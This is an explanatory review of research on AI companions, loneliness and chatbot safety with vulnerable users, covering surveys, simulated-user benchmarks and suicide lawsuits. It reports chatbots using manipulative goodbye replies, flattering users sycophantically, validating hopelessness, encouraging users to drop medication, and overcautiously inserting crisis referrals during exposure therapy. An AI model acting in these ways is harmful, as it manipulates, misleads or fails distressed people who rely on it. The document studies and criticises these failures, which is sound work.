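Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who became more emotionally isolated tended to turn to chatbots for company, and those who used chatbots this way more often tended to feel more isolated four months later. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other.

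The second half of that loop is less certain and rests on a single survey question. When the researchers used a broader measure of how connected people felt, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to chips, which a starving person should eat if there is nothing else but shouldn't let replace better food. She adds that nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, so her comparison is an informed guess about the group that matters most.

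### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of long-term use. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured how intensively participants used the chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. To measure well-being, it asked participants to rate six statements, including "I feel lonely" and "I am satisfied with my life".

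People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they also tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. Of the 331 people who were still using chatbots, 173 had described the relationship in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second. Some of them had apparently started using chatbots for entertainment and later came to see them as companions.

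Zhang and colleagues propose that sustained use lowers well-being by leaving less time for seeing people. In the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a tiny proposed effect, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being.

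The researchers conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being, but on their figures it accounts for only about a quarter of the link. After they accounted for in-person contact, a difference of 0.06 remained. They set this remainder aside because it was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero.

### What the Character.AI study cannot show

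Nearly two-thirds of the original participants (62.9%) did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had stopped using the website where the researchers recruited them. People who used chatbots intensively and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return, so contented heavy users were probably the most likely to drop out. If most of them were still contented a year later, the true link between heavy use and low well-being would be weaker than the one the researchers found.

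The researchers corrected statistically for the measured differences between those who returned and those who didn't. This helps, but it can't show what happened to people in the year after they left. If some heavy users dropped out because their lives had got much worse, the true link could also be stronger.

The researchers also didn't assign people to use Character.AI, so something else could explain the pattern they found. For example, a woman who moves to a new city for work might see fewer people, feel worse, and start spending her evenings with a chatbot. Her answers would fit the researchers' proposed path, even though the move caused all three changes. The chatbot might even have made her year easier.

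The study also measured in-person contact only in the second survey. Showing that chatbots displaced human contact would require evidence that contact fell after chatbot use rose. These data show only that heavier users were seeing less of other people at one point in time.

### How dependence could grow

Companions could plausibly isolate people, although these studies do not establish that they do. A friend may be asleep at three in the morning, tired of hearing about the same ex-boyfriend, or in need of comfort herself. A companion is always available, rarely criticises and needs nothing in return. De Freitas argues that this combination produces unusually strong attachments. It could also make ordinary friendships seem like hard work. Someone who stops calling a friend for six months may find it awkward to start again, which makes the companion even more attractive.

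Some users become very attached. In a survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of ChatGPT ranked it below all their human relationships. The difference may come from Replika's design or from the kind of person who chooses Replika.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for a month. By the third week, participants saw it in much the same way as their own companion. People who have learned to relate to one chatbot as a companion may therefore carry the habit to another, including one its maker never intended for companionship.

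De Freitas also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which a third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a real person. This is fairly direct evidence that companions sometimes replace human conversations. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the teenagers would have talked to a person without the companion.

Companies have a financial reason to encourage attachment. A companion app makes money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so the company loses revenue when a user makes friends and deletes it. Knox, Bradford and colleagues note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. A company could also encourage attachment unintentionally. If it trains a model on whatever keeps people talking, and dependent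 users talk the most, the model may learn to make people dependent.

A private therapist also loses income when a client recovers, but most therapists can fill the hour from a waiting list, and professional ethics forbid them from prolonging treatment for money. A companion company can serve millions of people at once, so it doesn't need existing users to leave to make room for new ones.

### When users try to leave

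De Freitas summarises an audit of how five major companion apps respond when users try to say goodbye. All five used emotionally manipulative replies to keep the conversation going. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them from leaving. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics made people stay longer.

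De Freitas thinks AI companions work by appealing to people's wish to look after others. A lonely person may turn to a companion for comfort, then feel responsible for it when it appears to be hurt. Leaving then means giving up the comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. Researchers have yet to test this hypothesis properly, but some users describe such feelings. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about how the companion would cope when the user was no longer around.

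They also point out that relationships with chatbots have no natural end. Children move out and colleagues change jobs, but a companion can stay on someone's phone indefinitely. They suggest giving companions a happy ending, like that of some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which would grow up, find a partner and leave home.

Manipulative responses to goodbyes are easier to prevent than most of the problems in this section. A company can instruct its chatbot to let users leave, and a regulator can check by testing how it responds to a few thousand goodbyes. All five apps used these tactics, which suggests that commercial pressure is strong, but not that companions have to work this way.

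### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Anyone who relies on an AI companion also relies on the company that runs it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI. In 11 of them, a service, character or model disappeared, as when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o or the makers of Woebot shut it down. In others, the companion remained but changed, as it did in 2023 when Replika removed erotic role-play without warning.

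The researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of these events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify the emotions in each post, and forums on unrelated subjects to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, about 22 would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no rise.

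The rise in suicidal expression was clearly larger when the change took away something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. Loneliness increased more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or keep using the previous version for a while. In 22 of the 30 cases, they offered none.

The study analysed posts, so it cannot show how many people became ill or whether anyone was physically harmed. Upset users may also have posted more than others, and the study included most changes only if users had visibly objected. But it is reasonable evidence that losing a companion upsets many of its most committed users, at least for a couple of weeks.

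Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or legal reasons. Character.AI, for instance, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after the suicide of a 14-year-old user led to legal pressure, and losing access greatly distressed some users. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to release companions now and fix them later, because the more people depend on a companion, the more harm a company may do by correcting it.

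A therapist who closes a practice would normally warn patients and refer them to someone else. A company could likewise give notice, let users save their conversations and direct vulnerable people to human help. A bankrupt company may have no staff left to do any of this, so a health service that recommended a companion would need its own plan for a shutdown.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

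The findings conflict partly because the studies covered different lengths of time. A companion could make someone feel better every evening and still leave them lonelier after a year, if they would otherwise have spent some of those evenings with friends. Researchers also assigned chatbots at random in the experiments that lasted minutes or weeks, but in the year-long studies they observed people who chose for themselves whether to use one. Nobody can yet tell whether the year-long results are worse because more time passed or because lonelier people chose to use companions more.

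How much a chatbot seems to relieve loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. It does well compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, but over two weeks it did no better than a one-sentence journal and worse than a fellow student. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot and a stranger brought similar relief, but their strangers talked for only 15 minutes and had little chance to become friends.

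According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This is worrying because they are among the people proponents most want to help. But one would expect the same result if companions had no effect, since having few social contacts tends to make people unhappy anyway.

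Feeling close to an AI companion may neither reduce nor increase loneliness much. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. Users with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups.

What the companion encourages people to do may matter more than how close they feel to it. In another experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. This result supports the modest use Zuckerberg described.

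A student with potential friends down the corridor may well be better off visiting them than spending the evening with an AI companion. A few hours of relief from loneliness each day could be worth having for someone housebound who has nobody to call, even if it never leads to anything more. But that person would also be the most likely to become dependent, and would suffer most if the company withdrew the product.

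## How conversations with vulnerable users go wrong

Symptom scores and loneliness ratings show how people felt after using a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote to them. Researchers mostly study how conversations go wrong by inventing vulnerable users, having them talk to chatbots, and scoring the replies.

General-purpose chatbots have become better at responding to users who say plainly that they want to die, but they do much worse when a user only hints at danger or argues with good advice. The companion apps that researchers have tested do worse than most general-purpose chatbots.

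### Why chatbots agree too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk, as ChatGPT did when it took both sides of Strad's argument with his partner.

Much of this comes from training. Once a language model has learned from a large body of text, people compare pairs of its replies and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If the people comparing replies favour those that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this bias in one of Anthropic's datasets, and that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so much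 that it became unreliable.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that even a slight bias can have a large effect. In the idealised training it analyses, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards.

Suppose a user says something false. Before this training, the chatbot would agree 30% of the time and correct the user 70% of the time. The people comparing replies prefer agreement in 60% of cases, odds of 1.5 to 1. With the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, each unit of β multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5, so it agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. If people had slightly preferred corrections, the same training would have made the chatbot less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose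 subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

That may fix only part of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only learned from text shifted towards an answer the user suggested, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But these models mostly kept their answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave in more often, including those that had not yet learned from people's preferences.

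These were factual questions, so the results may not carry over to conversations about distress. If they do, a chatbot might accept a user's claim that their friends are sick of them. A separate weakness is that it might abandon a sensible reply when told that it doesn't understand.

### How kind replies add up to harm

Suppose Nadia sings a wrong note at choir practice and tells her companion that everyone noticed. It replies that feeling exposed in front of a group is horrible. A week later she is tired and considers staying home, and it says it's fine to rest. The week after that, she mentions that nobody from the choir has asked where she was, and it replies that being forgotten hurts. When she decides to leave the choir, it praises her for putting herself first. She writes that it is the only one who understands her, and it replies that it will always be there to listen.

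Most people would accept any one of these replies from a friend. Together, they contributed to Nadia leaving her choir over one wrong note, and she still doesn't know whether anyone heard it. A CBT therapist would probably have asked her about that in the first week and suggested going back to find out. The third reply may have done the most damage, because it treated her guess that the choir had forgotten her as a fact.

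Training on people's preferences would not easily catch this. Someone comparing two replies to Nadia's third message without knowing what happens next may well choose the sympathetic one over the one that asks whether she had told anyone she would be away.

A chatbot's sympathy can worsen a range of mental health problems. People with depression often ruminate, going over the same painful thoughts without resolving them, and a chatbot that validates each thought can keep them ruminating. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask for the same reassurance again and again, and the chatbot may keep giving it. Someone with psychosis may take a chatbot's agreement as evidence for a delusion. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which a reply that would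 be supportive in many situations strengthens the thoughts or habits that keep the person unwell.

### Testing chatbots with simulated users

Weilnhammer's team built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for such loops. One language model plays the user, another is the chatbot being tested, and a third scores the chatbot's replies.

Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or coming to depend on the chatbot. There are 30 such profiles, and each was run three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The model playing the user was told to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

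The judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Scores were highest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and lowest with OCD. They were also lower for a comparison group of psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims, so the chatbots did not handle these conversations equally badly with everyone.

Anyone using an AI judge has to show that it judges as a clinician would. To test this, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. The AI judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41. The AI was about as good a judge as another clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about what counts as concerning. A chatbot's average score over dozens of conversations is much more reliable than its score for any one reply.

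The clinicians also found the simulated users fairly convincing, rating 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial.

### Missing the hint

Many people who are thinking about suicide don't say so directly. They may mention on Monday that they have given away a guitar they love, and on Thursday that their family would be less stressed without them. A safeguard that checks one message at a time may not connect the two.

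*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small open-source mental health chatbots in two ways. In the first test, the chatbots received 50 messages that stated a crisis outright, and they offered appropriate help in 85% to 92% of cases. The second test used a simulated patient whose distress and trust changed depending on how good each reply was. All three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that this patient revealed gradually, for example by wondering whether anyone would notice if they were gone.

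The team's software searched for the kinds of message most likely to lead to trouble and found 67 distinct paths to failure. In 15 of them, the chatbot missed a growing crisis. The most common type, which accounted for 19, was a validation spiral, in which the chatbot kept affirming the patient's hopelessness without offering another way to see things. A psychologist who reviewed some of the transcripts compared this to "practicing hopelessness".

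The 67 paths came from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often failures occur. Some may also be false alarms. In a check against human labels, an average of 73% of the failures the software flagged were real. If that rate held for the search, about 18 of the 67 paths were not failures.

Chatbots also struggle with harmful proposals that don't sound dangerous. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to approve two bad ideas from each. All ten opposed a boy with mania trying cocaine, and nine opposed another boy taking a knife to school. But nine approved of a depressed girl staying in her room for a month and talking only to her AI friends, and some offered to write to her parents in support of the plan. Three approved when she proposed joining those friends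 "in eternity", apparently without realising that she meant suicide.

Clark gives the total as 19 approvals out of 60, although his breakdowns by chatbot and by proposal both add up to 20. The two companion chatbots, Replika and Nomi, gave eight of the approvals. The test was small and rather informal. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the answers himself, and he pressed each chatbot to take a position. Still, the contrast between the responses to cocaine and to the month alone is informative. Almost any mention of a teenager using cocaine is a warning sign, but time alone can be healthy, so a chatbot has to consider the girl's depression to recognise the danger.

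*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these tests, found the same weakness in much better models. It simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios and 983 variations. When indirect signs of suicide risk came up, the models failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. Telling them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not change this figure.

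Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Mock's team could examine where things went wrong. When a teenager's first message contained a warning sign, the reasoning included the sign but did not identify it as a risk in 30% of cases. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not cover every necessary step, and only 14% when it covered them all.

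A model that deliberately skipped a step usually did so because the teenager had refused help. Respecting a refusal is often right, but a good counsellor would look for another way to raise the subject.

### How long conversations weaken safeguards

Safeguards that work early in a conversation may fail later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*).

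This is partly because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. At the start, the company's instructions may be most of the text the model receives. After 150 messages of 80 words each, those instructions might be a few hundred words alongside 12,000 others. That text includes the chatbot's own replies, so if it has agreed ten times, it becomes likely to agree again. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Hengesbach and Winters similarly said that what comes naturally to the model "is swayed by what's already been said".

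Hengesbach and Winters, who work for two American consumer groups, tested five popular Character.AI characters: four therapists and a psychiatrist. One researcher posed as an adult unhappy with their antidepressants and had a single conversation of 100 to 200 messages with each character.

At first, the characters generally advised against stopping the medication suddenly. Within about 15 messages, however, one therapist character was praising the user's bravery in deciding to stop. It later gave the user a plan for reducing the dose and encouraged them to set aside their doctor's advice. The psychiatrist character was more cautious, but about 90 messages after its first warning it also offered to help the user come off the drug. The test involved only five conversations, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a character that gives careful answers early on may not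 continue to do so.

The user in that test kept returning to the same wish, so persistence may have mattered more than length. SAFE-Teen separates the two better. Mock's team ran a conversation until the model refused a request, then continued it with the teenager accepting the refusal in one version and using emotional pressure to keep asking in another. The pressure raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for requests for a mental health diagnosis or help with substance misuse, and by about 10 points for advice on medication. The conversations were identical up to the refusal, so the teenager's reaction must have made the difference.

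When the teenager turned down an offer of outside help, the models failed to discourage emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often. Failing at this point is particularly bad because a teenager who won't talk to anyone else is the most likely to rely on the chatbot.

In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, but the simulated users were trying to elicit such replies. When Weilnhammer's team replaced the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much safer. In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply instead, and the chatbot's later replies were safer for at least five exchanges. A safeguard that catches the first bad reply might therefore prevent several later ones.

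Companies can also reduce drift. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones went wrong. The paper also describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 exchanges. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave worse replies as the conversation grew, while the October version was more stable. Most tests are shorter, but many people who become attached to a companion will have exchanged thousands of messages with it.

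### Staying in character

The instructions for companion chatbots describe a character, which creates a further problem because the model tends to write what that character would say. A chatbot playing a devoted boyfriend would have to break character to give the number of a crisis line. The chatbot playing a psychiatrist in the Character.AI test described itself leaning forward and putting down its pen. Such details make a conversation more absorbing and might make bad medical advice more persuasive.

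In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), who work mainly for a Singapore government agency, tested how companion apps handle a suicidal crisis. They simulated six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. The user had a suicide plan in half of the conversations and suicidal thoughts without a plan in the rest. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each through the apps' public interfaces, so unlike SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen, this test included any safeguards the companies had added.

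An AI judge counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging a plan, validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows the share of each product's 120 conversations in which the judge counted at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
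| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI personas used the same model, and the therapist did no better than the bully. This suggests that the underlying model or the company's other design choices matter more than the persona. Grok did about as badly as the companion apps, even though it is a general-purpose chatbot. It recognised the seriousness of the crisis in 85% of conversations, so its main failing was how it responded.

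When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5's rate improved from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's worsened from 65% to 100%. Even the safest product, Claude Sonnet 5, did at least one harmful thing in 46.7% of its conversations.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao's team do not report checking the AI judge's scores against human scores. The simulated users also sometimes wrote in Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, which some products may handle less well than others. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the judge would have to be very inaccurate to produce a gap as large as the one between 10% and 92.5%.

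### Whether newer models do better

SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots, including older and newer models from the same companies. GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The newer Gemini models also tended to be safer, but Grok 4 was the most concerning of the nine, which also included Meta's Llama 3.1. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released better models.

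Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.0 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 at 3.0. Because Claude models had also played the user and judged the replies, the team retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which is still low. One of the researchers is a Microsoft employee and another is a paid consultant to the company. The team did not test Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

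*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, reports that chatbots have become significantly better at responding when a simulated young person directly states a wish to die. Other progress is harder to measure because each research team uses its own scenarios and definition of failure.

SAFE-Teen found that the models of late 2026, given no special instructions, still failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied, with rates from 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each scenario had about nine versions, and a model that failed a criterion in any of them failed it for the whole scenario, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went badly. This scoring is a reasonable way to check whether a safeguard holds up under pressure, but it gives a higher failure rate than a typical teenager would experience.

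When the team told the models that the user was 13 to 17 and gave them safety instructions, the overall failure rate fell to 24.9%. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies still met the criterion only partly. Instructions evidently help more with behaviour that a company can forbid, such as romantic role-play, than with problems that the model has to detect without being told.

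Clinicians checked the AI judge's scoring of 30 conversations, and it matched their majority judgement 91% of the time. But most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement was lower on whether a reply was good enough, and there were only 58 of those judgements to compare.

### When caution does the damage

Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that a company can undermine treatment if it responds to these problems by making its chatbot offer reassurance and a crisis line whenever someone mentions danger.

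Their main example is prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the fear, learning from experience that it is bearable. A therapist who keeps interrupting to say that they are safe helps the patient avoid the fear, which is the habit the therapy is meant to break.

The team gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind. For three of the models, between 34% and 42% of replies contained the words "you are safe". AI judges also found 274 replies that inappropriately mentioned crisis lines or emergency services. In 49 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated a patient's memory as if it were happening in the present. When one patient recalled being held hostage, it told them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only two of the 274 misplaced referrals,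 so a model can be cautious without making this mistake so often.

This is good evidence that some models handle exposure therapy badly, but weaker evidence that safety training is to blame, because the researchers did not compare the same model before and after that training. No clinicians scored the replies, and the three AI judges often disagreed about whether a reply was appropriate. The paper also reports that quality collapsed when patients were at imminent risk, but it tested only six such scenarios and gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in them (0.72 and 0.33).

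A second experiment is less convincing. The team took 29 ordinary CBT exercises, on topics such as housework or sleep, and added a line expressing serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. They had told the models not to mention crisis services unless the danger was imminent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed most of the exercises but added a safety message in 31% of them, which the researchers counted against it. Two other models continued without acknowledging the distress, and the researchers called them robust. Most therapists would stop to ask about a remark like that, and a chatbot that ignored it would probably fail under Mock's criteria.

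How cautious a chatbot should be depends on the context it has. A therapy chatbot that has started an exposure exercise can tell that the patient is describing a memory. ChatGPT may be unable to tell whether someone describing an attack is remembering it or still in danger. Asking is better than assuming either, but if the chatbot has to guess, an unnecessary referral seems a smaller mistake than missing real danger.

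Ending the conversation is a more drastic form of caution. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue to a therapist who walks out when a session gets difficult. They note that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, and that a dropped call can interrupt a crisis line's efforts to calm someone down. They accept that this evidence doesn't prove chatbot refusals are harmful, because nobody has tested this properly. A company could instead have its chatbot refuse to discuss a plan but stay in the conversation while the user contacts someone.

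### What simulated users cannot show

None of these tests can show how often real users meet such failures, because the researchers chose the users. SIM-VAIL gave equal weight to each of its 30 profiles, but people with mania who want a chatbot to glorify it are presumably a tiny share of the public. Nobody knows what share of real conversations are like those in a test, but if it were one in 1,000 and a chatbot failed in half of them, they would produce one failure in every 2,000 conversations.

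Simulated users may also behave differently from real people, who might get bored, go to bed or call a sister halfway through a conversation. Clinicians thought most of the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen sounded realistic, but no real teenagers assessed them. Most of the conversations had 20 exchanges or fewer, so the tests may also miss problems that take longer to develop, as Nadia's did. SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen tested models without all the features of the finished apps. Those apps might have a crisis detector that makes them safer or a memory that makes users more attached.

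A bad reply does not always lead to harm. One person might laugh at a chatbot's advice to leave the choir, while another might follow it. Morrin and colleagues add that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

A chatbot can also harm someone without giving a single bad reply, for example if they stay up until four every morning talking to it. To detect this, Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how strongly they want to keep talking, and later asking how they slept. They also want users to be able to donate their transcripts, so that researchers can link these to health records and find out who later harmed themselves or went into hospital.

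## What is known about harm to real users

Some people have died by suicide or become delusional after months of conversation with a chatbot, and some of their families blame the company that made it. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause or prevent such harm.

A user's account or a lawsuit can at best show that a chatbot affected the outcome in one case. A clinical case report adds a doctor's examination of the patient. Company data can show how many users are in distress, but only studies that compare large groups of people can show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of harm.

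### What users report

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. One wrote that on at least one occasion Replika was almost certainly the only reason they had not taken their own life.

These students know things about their own state of mind that no researcher can observe, so it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts. But the 3% figure does not measure the share of Replika users whose lives it saves. The students had all used Replika for at least a month, and people who found it useless or upsetting had probably given up sooner. The survey also could not include anyone who had died. Most people who consider suicide do not attempt it, so some of the students might have recovered without Replika.

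The same person can have both good and bad experiences. One user described online how a general-purpose chatbot spent several days arguing against their reasons for suicide and suggested a therapist. When that conversation reached its maximum length, the user started a new one with summaries of the old. The chatbot then began to support the reasoning it had opposed. The user thought the summaries had kept their own arguments but lost the nuances. They had not saved either conversation, so nobody can check this explanation.

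### Garcia v. Character.AI

Lawsuits can provide better evidence than people's memories, because courts can order companies to hand over transcripts. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

The first widely reported case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and others that October. She alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

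Character.AI argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the claim, and that product liability law did not apply to a service like its own. In an early ruling, the judge let the case continue and treated the chatbot as a product for the liability claims, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes. At that stage, a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

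No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, without disclosing the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won, so the settlement is weak evidence about the cause of his death.

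### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed him to harm himself, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Morrin and colleagues report more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

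OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. A hundred referrals in 3,000 messages is about one in every 30, so many harmful replies could have come between them. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what he would have done without ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. People who already have such thoughts are probably the most likely to be affected by a bad reply.

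San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. The company supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas people harmed by a service usually have to prove carelessness. Deciding this question will not establish how often ChatGPT harms people.

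One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after he told it he was suicidal. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT six months earlier to respond better in such conversations. If the allegation is true, the update did not prevent a serious failure.

### Lawsuits by state governments

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. It accused Character.AI's maker of leading children to self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children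 who were considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a notice from a privacy group.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including tools for parents and software that estimates a user's age. It added that pointing to this work "will not bring a child back" (Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026)).

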